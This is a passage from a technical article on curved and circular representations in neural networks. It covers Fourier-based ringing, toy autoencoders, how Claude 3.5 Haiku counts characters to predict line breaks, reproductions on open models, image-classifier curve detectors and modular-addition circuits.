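| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Slow circle plus fast circle | 4 | 0.30 |
| One axis per value | 150 | 1.41 |

The third code places a value with angle θ at (cos θ, sin θ, cos 10θ, sin 10θ)/√2. Each step between values moves θ by 2.4 degrees and the angle of the fast circle by 24 degrees, so neighbours are about seven times as far apart as on a plain circle. But after 15 steps the fast circle is back where it started, and only the slow circle separates the two values. They are 0.44 apart, not much more than the 0.30 between neighbours. Noise large enough to confuse neighbours will therefore sometimes cause an error of 15 characters. A curve that winds more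 tightly separates neighbours better, but it also passes closer to itself.

Gurnee and colleagues give a second, computational reason. Attention compares information at two positions in the text by taking a dot product. If a model stores the character count i and the line width k on straight lines from the origin, the dot product is proportional to i × k, so it grows with both numbers and has no peak where they are close together. If both quantities lie on a circle, a matrix can rotate the count by a fixed angle before the comparison, so the dot product peaks when the count is, say, five characters short of the width.

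This second reason applies to attention more than to ReLU layers. A ReLU unit can compare two straight codes in one step when both numbers are in the same activation. For example, ReLU(i − k + 5) is zero until fewer than five characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues inferred both reasons from one trained model and didn't train networks with different amounts of noise or limits on length. One of their observations does fit the resolution argument. The number of characters remaining covers a shorter range than the count and occupies a smaller subspace.

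### Where ringing comes from

A code with fewer dimensions than values can't make all distant values unrelated. Instead, the similarity between two points on the curve tends to fall below zero and rise again as they move apart, a pattern called ringing.

Take points spread evenly around a circle. Suppose the ideal similarity between two points Δ degrees apart falls in a straight line from 1 at Δ = 0 to 0 at Δ = 60, and stays at 0 beyond that. A sum of cosine waves, called a Fourier series, can reproduce this function:

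f(Δ) = 0.167 + 0.304 cos Δ + 0.228 cos 2Δ + 0.135 cos 3Δ + 0.057 cos 4Δ + …

The constant is the average similarity over the whole circle. The coefficient of cos nΔ is (6/π²)(1 − cos(60n°))/n².

Each term has a cost in dimensions. The constant needs one dimension. Each wave needs two, because cos n(θ − θ′) = cos nθ cos nθ′ + sin nθ sin nθ′, which is the dot product of two points on a circle. Five dimensions therefore have room for the constant and the first two waves. The point for the angle θ is

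γ(θ) = (0.41, 0.55 cos θ, 0.55 sin θ, 0.48 cos 2θ, 0.48 sin 2θ)

The dot product of two such points equals the first three terms of f. At Δ = 0 these terms add up to only 0.699, so dividing by 0.699 gives the cosine similarity:

| Degrees apart | Similarity wanted | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 90 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 120 | 0 | −0.14 |
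| 180 | 0 | 0.13 |

The full series is zero beyond 60 degrees only because all its waves cancel there. Without the faster waves, the cancellation is incomplete. The central peak widens, and the similarity dips to −0.16 at 109 degrees before rising again. With two more dimensions, the third wave can be included, which reduces the deepest dip to −0.08 and adds another oscillation.

Before the rescaling, this code matches the wanted similarities as closely as any five-dimensional arrangement can, measured by squared error, because the waves it leaves out contribute less than the ones it keeps.

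This derivation doesn't involve ReLU. A ReLU layer's own activations can't show the negative part of the ringing, because their dot products are never negative. The negative part can appear in the residual stream, or in the layer's activations after a researcher subtracts their average.

Gurnee and colleagues made the same construction with 150 unit vectors, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to vectors further away. They kept only the five directions that accounted for most of the similarity pattern, which produced ringing. The circle had ripples when plotted along the top three directions. They describe the original 150-dimensional curve as highly curved, and the ripples as what remains of that curvature in five dimensions.

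The Fourier construction also allows a single matrix to slide the whole curve along itself, which most winding curves do not. The matrix rotates the first circle by an angle α and the second by 2α, moving every point γ(θ) to γ(θ + α). Attention needs this shift to compare a count with a slightly larger line width.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether ripples appear without being built from waves. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, arranged in a circular order. Each point attracted the six nearest points on either side in that order and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their dot products showed two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions increased the curvature. Some runs got stuck in poor arrangements, but the researchers could usually fix this by widening the zone and then narrowing it again.

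The force law printed in their appendix doesn't quite match this description. Its attraction falls to zero at the third neighbour and becomes repulsion from the fourth to the sixth, so anyone repeating the simulation would need to check which version to use. The simulated curves also generally lack a matrix that slides them along themselves, so the simulation explains the ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not the ability to shift the count by a fixed amount.

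Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal, but that depends on how similar the representations of different values should be. If the ideal similarity were cos Δ, a plain circle in two dimensions would achieve it exactly, without ripples. Their argument assumes that a model benefits from making distant values unrelated. That is plausible for a count that has to be accurate to within a few characters, but less so for a quantity that later layers use only roughly.

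### A toy model that breaks the circle into units

In the simulation, the points form a continuous curve, but a small trained network that Chris Olah and Josh Batson described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) may behave differently. They started from a puzzle about image classifiers. A network could store the orientation of a curved edge in one unit, or its sine and cosine in two, but researchers had found about ten units in one classifier, each of which responded to a limited range of orientations.

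Olah and Batson used the network from the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues. It compresses a list of features x into a few numbers Wx and then reconstructs the list as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns exchanged. In the main experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the features were independent of one another. Olah and Batson instead placed a large number of features at evenly spaced angles φ around a circle. For each training example they picked a random angle θ and a random magnitude m, and switched on the features near θ:

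x_φ = m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ is within 90ℓ degrees of θ, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ determines how finely the network has to resolve the angle. With ℓ = 1/3, only features within 30 degrees of θ are on. If θ is 90 degrees and m is 2, the feature at 90 degrees has the value 2, the one at 100 degrees has 1.73, and the one at 120 degrees has 0.

When ℓ = 1, a plain circle in two dimensions solves the problem exactly. The network can store (m cos θ, m sin θ). The weighted sum for the feature at φ is then m cos(φ − θ), and ReLU removes the negative half.

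This doesn't work for smaller ℓ. A negative bias can make each feature's response narrower, but the width then depends on m. A bias that limits the response to 30 degrees on either side when m = 1 allows 64 degrees when m = 2. Unless the network has extra dimensions for faster waves, some error remains.

Olah and Batson reported that the features clustered into discrete units instead of covering the circle continuously. They called this emergent discretization and suggested that it may be what researchers mean by features. If so, a network could come to represent a continuous quantity with a few directions, each covering a range of values.

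They presented the results as extremely preliminary and warned that the clustering at the smallest length scale may be an optimisation failure, in which gradient descent got stuck in a suboptimal arrangement. The clusters would then reflect the training procedure rather than an advantage of discrete units.

### Circles from correlated data

Olah and Batson built the circle into their data by switching on neighbouring features together. Prieto and colleagues studied how much of the geometry such correlations can explain, and how it changes with the number of dimensions.

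They generated artificial documents that each contain some of the twelve months. Each document has a central month, and a month is more likely to appear the closer it is to the centre. With their default settings, a document centred on January has a 95% chance of including January, 91% for February, 62% for March, 12% for April and about 0.1% for July.

They then trained two kinds of autoencoder to compress these twelve yes-or-no features into m numbers and reconstruct them. One kind was entirely linear and the other applied ReLU to its output. The linear network always used the top m principal components of the data, which arrange the months in a circle. The ReLU network's solution depended on m:

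- Below six dimensions, it learned the same circular layout as the linear network.
- From six to ten dimensions, it arranged the months in antipodal pairs, in which two months have opposite directions.
- At twelve dimensions, each month had a direction orthogonal to all the others.

The reconstruction formula helps to explain the change. Feature i comes out as

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

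where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all the other features. In most accounts of superposition, this sum is noise. But if January and February usually occur together, giving them similar directions means that each helps to reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and a circle puts it to use because neighbouring months have similar directions.

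Antipodal pairs depend on ReLU instead. If January and July have opposite directions, an active January pushes the reconstruction of July below zero, and ReLU removes the error by setting it back to zero. Elhage and colleagues showed that such negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. Twelve features make six pairs, so giving each pair its own axis takes at least six dimensions, which is also the number at which the circle disappeared.

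Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the circular solution. If a network stores d features with directions of length about 1 and relies on ReLU to remove interference, its squared weights add up to about d. If it instead projects the data onto m principal components, its squared weights add up to m. For twelve months in two dimensions, the sum is about 12 for the first solution and 2 for the circular one.

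The same pattern appeared in a ReLU autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia passages, where the months formed a circle even with 1,000 dimensions available. A linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", which helped the network reconstruct it. With more dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals were still arranged in order. Months are more frequent, so errors on them add more to the loss, and the network gives them separate dimensions first.

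In these networks, each month is a separate feature with its own straight direction. The twelve directions form a circle, but the circle doesn't encode a continuous quantity. Prieto and colleagues conclude that finding such a circle in a language model isn't enough to refute the view that features are one-dimensional.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of such patterns. It starts from word embeddings, which approximate a table of how much more often than chance each pair of words occurs together. For two month names, that number depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. The best low-dimensional approximation of such a table consists of sine and cosine waves, for the same reason as in the ringing example, except that the similarity function f now comes from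 the text.

They found that co-occurrence among months falls off roughly exponentially with distance. In that case, for many evenly spaced values around a circle, the radius of the nth wave's circle is proportional to

1/√(1 + n²λ²)

where λ is the distance, in radians, over which the co-occurrence score falls by a factor of about 2.7. If λ corresponds to three months, the second circle has 56% of the radius of the first. The slowest wave gives the visible circle and the faster ones give the ripples.

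The theory also predicts sinusoidal coordinates for quantities that don't wrap around, such as historical years. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the year from these coordinates and found that each faster wave made the estimate more precise. Extra curvature can therefore improve a linear readout by providing more wave shapes to combine into a straight ramp.

The circle of months survived in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. The use of many other words also varies with the season, so their co-occurrence with each month still reflects the month's position in the year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. Its results include the circle of months as the cyclic case and a spherical layout for celestial objects.

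This account explains circles of words without any need for high resolution. It doesn't directly explain the curve for character count, because tokens don't come with a running character count and the model has to compute it before representing it. The resolution argument explains that curve more naturally.

### When one direction is enough

The resolution argument also implies that a line is enough for many quantities. Suppose vectors can't be longer than 1 and values must be at least 0.1 apart to be distinguishable despite noise. A line from −1 to 1 then has room for 21 values, and a circle for 62. A ten-point scale of how positive a review is would fit on the line, while a count to 150 wouldn't fit on either.

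The representation only has to separate the values that later layers need to distinguish, which can be far fewer than the values the quantity can take. If a later layer only uses whether a line is longer than 60 characters, lengths around 60 need to be well separated, but confusing 141 with 142 does no harm.

A line also uses fewer dimensions. The curve in the ringing example takes up five dimensions that other features could have used. A character count is present at almost every token, so Gurnee and colleagues consider its subspace harder to share through superposition.

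Elhage and colleagues suspected that nonlinear representations are generally inefficient for neural networks. They thought a code that packs two numbers into one would probably be worthwhile only for saving space across many layers of the residual stream. They expected ordinary superposition to do better when features are sparse and many dimensions are available.

A weighted sum can recover a feature's value from a gentle curve, though not from a packed code, so the curve's main drawback is that it uses more dimensions than a straight line. Whether its benefits justify the extra dimensions depends on how finely the network must distinguish the feature's values and on what it computes from them next.

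Prieto and colleagues gave small ReLU networks two tasks that illustrate how the computation affects the shape of the code. In the first, a network received two US cities and had to name the direction from one to the other, such as north-west. Subtracting coordinates solves this task, and the network learned straight codes for the two coordinates. Linear probes predicted the positions of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the subspace for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only that subspace.

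In the second task, a network had to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 gives 0. A circle places 112 and 0 next to each other, as they are in this arithmetic, while a line places them at opposite ends. Adding a number corresponds to a rotation of the circle. The network learned sines and cosines of the inputs. Accuracy was 94% when only those components were kept, and removing them reduced it to 3%.

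Neither network could have learned its geometry from correlations, because each pair of inputs appeared only once. In each case the geometry fits the arithmetic, with straight coordinates for subtraction and circles for addition that wraps around. But the two networks also differed in depth and other training settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

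## How does a language model count characters with a curve?

The most detailed account of a curved code in a language model describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line will end. Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model makes this prediction, from the layers that compute the count to the layers that predict either a line break or another word.

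### The line-breaking task

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own identifying number. These numbers don't indicate how many characters a token has, and the text doesn't specify its line width. The main example in the study has lines of at most 50 characters and stops 42 characters into one: "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline, the token that ends a line. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should continue the line.

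For a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

Earlier lines help because each break narrows down the width. The Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, begins with a line of 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would have made it 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters and the next word is "a", so the width must be 40 or 41.

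To make the decision, the model has to add up token lengths to get the current line's character count, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that token length, character count, line width and characters remaining each lie on a curve in a small subspace of the residual stream.

### Ten features, six dimensions and a linear probe

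They first tried linear probes and edits to activations but made little progress, partly because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for. They then turned to a dictionary of ten million features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They averaged each feature's activation at each character count and found ten features with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features for higher counts are less precise. Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar tuning curves.

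The overlap suggested that the features were approximating a continuous curve, much as a few straight segments can approximate an arc. To see the curve, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 points. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among these points. The points form a helix-like shape along the first three components and a more complicated twist along the next three. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages of the rebuilt activations followed nearly the same path, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

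Yet a linear probe also recovers the count from the activations after layer 1, with an R² of 0.985. This is compatible with a curve because a probe measures movement along one direction and ignores movement in all the others. Take a helix that places a value u, between −1 and 1, at the point

(u, cos(180u°), sin(180u°))

The first coordinate is u itself, so a probe that reads only this coordinate has an R² of exactly 1. But only a quarter of the variance among the points lies along that axis, and the rest comes from the circle that the other two coordinates trace. A high R² therefore shows that the count rises steadily along some direction, but not that the points lie on a line, because it doesn't measure whether the activation also changes in other directions.

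An R² of 0.985 still leaves a typical error of about five characters, assuming all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error after layer 1 was the same. Noise in the model's estimate therefore probably limits accuracy more than the probe's linearity does. At this stage, the model can't reliably tell 41 characters from 42, although the resolution argument for curves implies that it should. The responses do become more sharply peaked over the next few layers, and the ringing becomes stronger too.

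### How attention heads build the curve

The model computes the character count from token lengths, mainly with attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key weights determine how much attention each token receives, and these amounts add up to 1. Its value and output weights determine what the head copies from each token.

Gurnee and colleagues describe how a single attention head could count characters. Suppose each token since the last newline receives 5% of the attention and the newline receives the rest. The newline contributes nothing, while each of the other tokens contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a length equal to the token's number of characters. After tokens of 7, 4 and 5 characters, the head's output has a length of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. This method places the count on a straight line. It works for up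 to 20 tokens, at which point no attention is left for the newline.

Each counting head in layer 0, the model's first layer, specialises in a different stretch of the line. For the first s tokens, a head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to r of them. Tokens average about four characters, so the head's output points towards a count of about 4s when all its attention is on the newline and about 4(s + r) when none is. With s = 4 and r = 8, these counts are 16 and 48. The head then adjusts its output up if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and down if they are shorter.

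Each of these heads writes almost along a single direction, but their sum curves for the same reason that a ReLU layer's path does, which is that the path turns when a different unit starts to change. Suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 along the direction (1, 0) over the first 40 characters, and a second head's does the same along (0, 1) over the next 40. Their sum goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns 90 degrees and continues to (1, 1).

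Heads in layer 1 repeat the process with the rough count from layer 0 as an additional input. Each head's output is already curved because it copies a curved input. The five most important heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers together reach 0.97.

The bends therefore come mostly from attention shifting between tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has feed-forward layers, which correspond to the ReLU layers in earlier examples, but the attention heads affected the count four times as much. Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of this part of their analysis, so their effect on the curve is unknown.

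### How the model notices the end of the line

The model stores the width of the previous line at the newline token that ended it. It seems to compute this width much as it computes the character count, but with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues didn't determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest, or an average that favours recent lines.

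Because the count is at the current token and the width at an earlier one, an attention head can compare them. The head multiplies the current activation x by its query weights and the earlier activation y by its key weights, and takes the dot product of the results:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

The higher this score is relative to those of other tokens, the more attention the newline receives.

To find out what these weights do to the two curves, Gurnee and colleagues trained one probe for each count and one for each line width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the directions for equal counts and widths were the most similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. They then multiplied the count probes by one head's query weights and the width probes by its key weights. The similarity reached almost 1 and peaked where the count was slightly below the width.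 A randomly chosen head from the same layer produced almost no pattern.

The researchers call a head of the first kind a boundary head. Its weights rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. Suppose, as a simplification, that a count of i characters lies on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k at 2k degrees, and the head's weights rotate the count by 10 degrees. The score is then

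cos(2(k − i − 5)°)

The score equals 1 for 45 characters in a 50-character line and for 95 characters in a 100-character line, so one rotation works for every width. With only 20 characters in the 50-character line, the score is 0.64. The real curve has faster waves that make the peak narrower. The softmax, which turns scores into amounts of attention, exaggerates differences between scores, which suppresses the weaker peaks that ringing creates.

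For this to work, a single matrix must be able to slide the curve along itself, as it can for a curve made of sine and cosine waves. The measured curve is close to this form. Waves explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the directions that explain the most variance. Some of the difference arises because the features' ranges widen, which evenly spaced waves can't reproduce.

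### Why one dimension isn't enough for the rotation

Rotation can't shift codes along a straight line as it can along a curve. If the codes lie on straight lines starting at the origin, the score is proportional to i × k, where i is the character count and k is the line width. So 30 characters in a 100-character line score higher (3,000) than 50 characters in a 50-character line (2,500). Shifting the codes doesn't help, because the score becomes (ai + b)(ck + d), which is still linear in i for any given k.

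A score such as −(k − i − 5)² would peak at the right distance for every width. But multiplying it out gives

−k² − i² + 2ik + 10k − 10i − 25

which contains the squares of i and k as well as i and k themselves. An activation that stores both i and i² in separate dimensions traces a parabola. The squared score therefore also requires a curve in at least two dimensions.

This explains why the boundary head needs a curve, but not why training produced the rotation. A head could instead copy the line width to the current token, where a ReLU unit can compare straight codes.

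### Three heads for one distance

A single boundary head's output is ambiguous because it rises and falls as the end of the line approaches. One head in the study produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads at several layers, with different offsets within each set. In the layer that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, one head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is nearly one-dimensional. Their sum is a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced, so it separates 5 from 17. For distances below 40, two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining.

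### Does the next word fit?

About 90% of the way through the model, the activations contain the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of each quantity from 1 to 15. Each set of averages forms a gently curved path, and the two paths lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

Because this arrangement puts the number of characters remaining, i, and the length of the next token, j, along separate directions, a weighted sum can compute j − i. The line should break when j − i is above zero, so a plane separates "break" from "continue". In the main example, 8 characters remain. The word "aluminum" needs 9 with its space and "tin" needs 4, so they fall on opposite sides of the plane. If the model added both counts along the same direction, it could only recover i + j, and it could not distinguish a 3-character word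 with 10 characters remaining from a 10-character word with 3 remaining.

The researchers fitted the plane to averages in three dimensions and then tested it on individual tokens from real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that a random position where the line breaks scores higher than a random position where it doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the remaining errors come from the three-dimensional summary and some from the model's mistakes about the next word.

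The model uses the plane to compare the remaining space with the length of one likely next word. An ideal predictor would consider every possible next word and move the probability of those that don't fit to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by comparing the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The predictions were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to work this way. The researchers also left open how the model handles words made of several tokens.

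### What happens when researchers edit the count

The geometry above comes from measuring activations, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the effect of editing them. In one experiment, they set the activation's components in the count subspace to zero at a single early layer, and did the same with random subspaces of equal dimension as a baseline. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. The model therefore needs the information in this subspace for line breaks and little else. But the experiment doesn't test whether the curve's shape matters, because the same edit would also have removed a count encoded along a straight line.

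A second experiment replaced the count instead of removing it. At the end of the "aluminum" example, the true count is 42. To make it c, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for c:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens, and set the count at the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace changed whether the model predicted a newline.

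This is stronger evidence than the removal, because it shows that later layers treat a position in these six dimensions as a particular count. But it doesn't show that the model depends on the curvature, because the researchers moved the activation from one point on the curve to another and didn't compare points on the curve with points between them. They also report the result for only one passage. Similar edits to the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining had similar effects.

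A third test altered the text to interfere with the attention heads. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list code changes. A head that attends to "@@" instead of the previous newline should produce the wrong count. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of the line disrupted the prediction of a newline.

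The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79. A few lowered it substantially, and most of these were symbols common in code. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline also tended to disrupt the prediction more, which is consistent with the account of the counting heads.

### Reproductions on open models

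Three studies from 2026 looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They are small, each limited to one model or one line width, and none has passed peer review.

The broadest comes from Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, who wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and examined seven models. For each model, they found the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best, and measured how much of the variance among the average activations lay in three dimensions:

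| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% across Gemma 3 sizes |
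| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% across GPT-2 sizes |

In the models with accurate probes, the averages followed a smooth path in order of the count. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, selected sparse autoencoder features closely reproduced this path. Many of these features had hill-shaped tuning curves, whose peaks together covered nearly the whole line.

The details differ from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best layer was never one of the first two, and three dimensions held most of the variance, compared with six for Haiku's curve. The probes were less accurate. With counts spread evenly up to 150, the best R², 0.868, corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters, roughly three times the error in Haiku. A coarser count needs less curvature, which might explain why fewer dimensions were enough, but the experiment used only one line width, while the original used 28.

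The largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so a model's size doesn't explain whether it learns the task. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the formatting of the training text matters more. The accuracy of the probe doesn't predict success either, since Pythia-160m had a slightly better probe than Pythia-410m but predicted far fewer line breaks. Sinii and Balagansky ran no interventions, so they can't tell whether these models use the curve.

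*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B on passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped at widths from 30 to 80 characters. In the early layers, the average activations formed roughly a line, with the larger counts squeezed together at one end. A smooth spiral appeared only around layers 18 to 22, which fits the late peak that Sinii and Balagansky found in the same model. Interventions on the count subspace had a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral appears, which suggests that the model already uses the count while the code is still close to a line. The spiral could still matter, since an early edit has more layers left to influence.

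They also compared individual feed-forward units with features from a transcoder, a learned dictionary that approximates what a feed-forward layer computes. At layer 20, eight transcoder features had clean peaks at particular counts, and seven of them followed the tuning curve of a single unit. So feed-forward units in this model have the peaked responses that Gurnee and colleagues described in terms of dictionary features. This doesn't establish where the curve comes from, because the units could be responding to a curve that attention built earlier.

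The third study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found a helix-like count curve at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's top three principal directions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. This repeats the original removal experiment on an open model.

They also tried to improve the model by correcting its curve. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the average activation for each count towards an idealised helix, without training on the model's predictions. On documents wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters, the average error in placing a line break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6, but the two methods differed by less than half a character once the model had processed five or more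 lines.

The improvement suggests that the helix matters for the task. But when Todd and colleagues inserted the idealised curve directly into the original model, that model didn't perform as well as the one trained towards the helix. The training must therefore also have changed something outside the subspace they were correcting.

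## Where else have circles, helices and other curves been found?

Attention builds most of the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so that curve isn't good evidence about ReLU units. Two older lines of research examined networks in which ReLU units do more of the computation. One studied an image classifier that detects curved edges, and the other studied small networks that add numbers on a circle. In language models, researchers have since found circles of weekdays and months, helices of numbers, and bent paths of colours, dates and years. Some researchers edited the curve and measured how the output changed, while others only showed that the curve exists.

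### Curve detectors in an image classifier

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten ReLU units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. These units respond to curved edges, such as the rim of a clock. Each has a preferred orientation, with a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve around it, and does not activate when an edge is more than about 45 degrees away from that orientation. The unit examined most closely was active in only 11% of cases.

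As a curved edge turns through 360 degrees, the ten activations trace a closed loop, like the eight-unit code for an angle. If the units' preferred orientations were evenly spaced, two or three units would be active at any time, but the real spacing has two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues partly attributed the gaps to other units that each respond to two different orientations.

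In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found additional curve detectors at orientations the ten individual units miss. The layer therefore covers the orientations more evenly than those units do alone. Gorton later studied these features as a manifold, and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* lists that manifold among its examples of loops.

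The loop becomes cleaner from layer to layer. Curve detectors in the two preceding layers also respond weakly to edges that face the opposite way, which brings opposite points of the loop closer together, but the ten later units lack this response.

The evidence that these units detect curved edges is strong. Cammarata and colleagues sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, and found that the labels matched the strength of one unit's response. Simple drawings of curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above average. *Curve Circuits* (2021) described a network with handmade weights whose curve units respond much like the learned ones. These experiments examine what makes the units fire, but not what the classifier later does with the loop.

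### How ReLU units add angles

Researchers have traced the circle all the way to the output in small networks that add numbers modulo p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and only learned to add unseen ones after about 10,000 passes through the data. It never learned to add unseen pairs without weight decay or a similar penalty.

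The trained network places each number a at the angle

A = 360° × k × a / 113

on five circles, one for each of the values k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add a and b, it has to turn the angles A and B into the sine and cosine of A + B. It can then score each possible answer c, with angle C, by a weighted sum:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

This score is highest when c is the correct answer. A wrong answer may score nearly as high on one circle, but it scores badly on others, so the correct answer has the highest total over five circles.

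The difficult step is to compute cos(A + B), because it equals cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a weighted sum can't multiply. A ReLU unit can get there without multiplying if it receives cos A + cos B. By a standard identity,

cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2)

If the difference A − B stays fixed, the unit receives a plain cosine wave in u = (A + B)/2, and ReLU cuts off the negative half. The result is a sum of waves:

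ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + (1/2) cos u + (2/3π) cos 2u − (2/15π) cos 4u + …

The second harmonic, cos 2u, is exactly cos(A + B). The unit's output therefore contains the term

(4/3π) × |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B)

The absolute value appears because ReLU keeps the other half of the wave when the first factor is negative. This reverses the sign of the cos u term but leaves the cos 2u term unchanged.

A few more units remove the unwanted terms. Let unit φ receive cos(A − φ) + cos(B − φ), and take φ = 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees with readout weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. The constant, the cos u wave and the cos 4u wave all cancel, which leaves

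|cos((A − B)/2)| × [1.70 cos(A + B) + 0.15 cos 3(A + B) + …]

With more values of φ, the small extra waves cancel too. Other readout weights on the same units give sin(A + B).

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this formula in trained networks. They trained two kinds of one-layer ReLU transformer to add modulo 59. In one kind they held attention constant, so the network could combine the two inputs only by adding them. Its embeddings formed circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the formula

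|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

accounted for 99% of the variance in the network's output scores. The same formula without the first factor accounted for 75%. That isn't a sign that the network partly follows the simpler formula, because even scores that matched the full formula exactly would give about 80%.

The Pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction identifies a slice that corresponds to the answer. The Clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines and has no factor that depends on A − B.

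The factor makes some sums hard for the Pizza algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the factor is 0.97 for the first sum and 0.26 for the second. For 1 + 7 it is zero, because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so one circle isn't enough to determine whether the answer is 8 or 10. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

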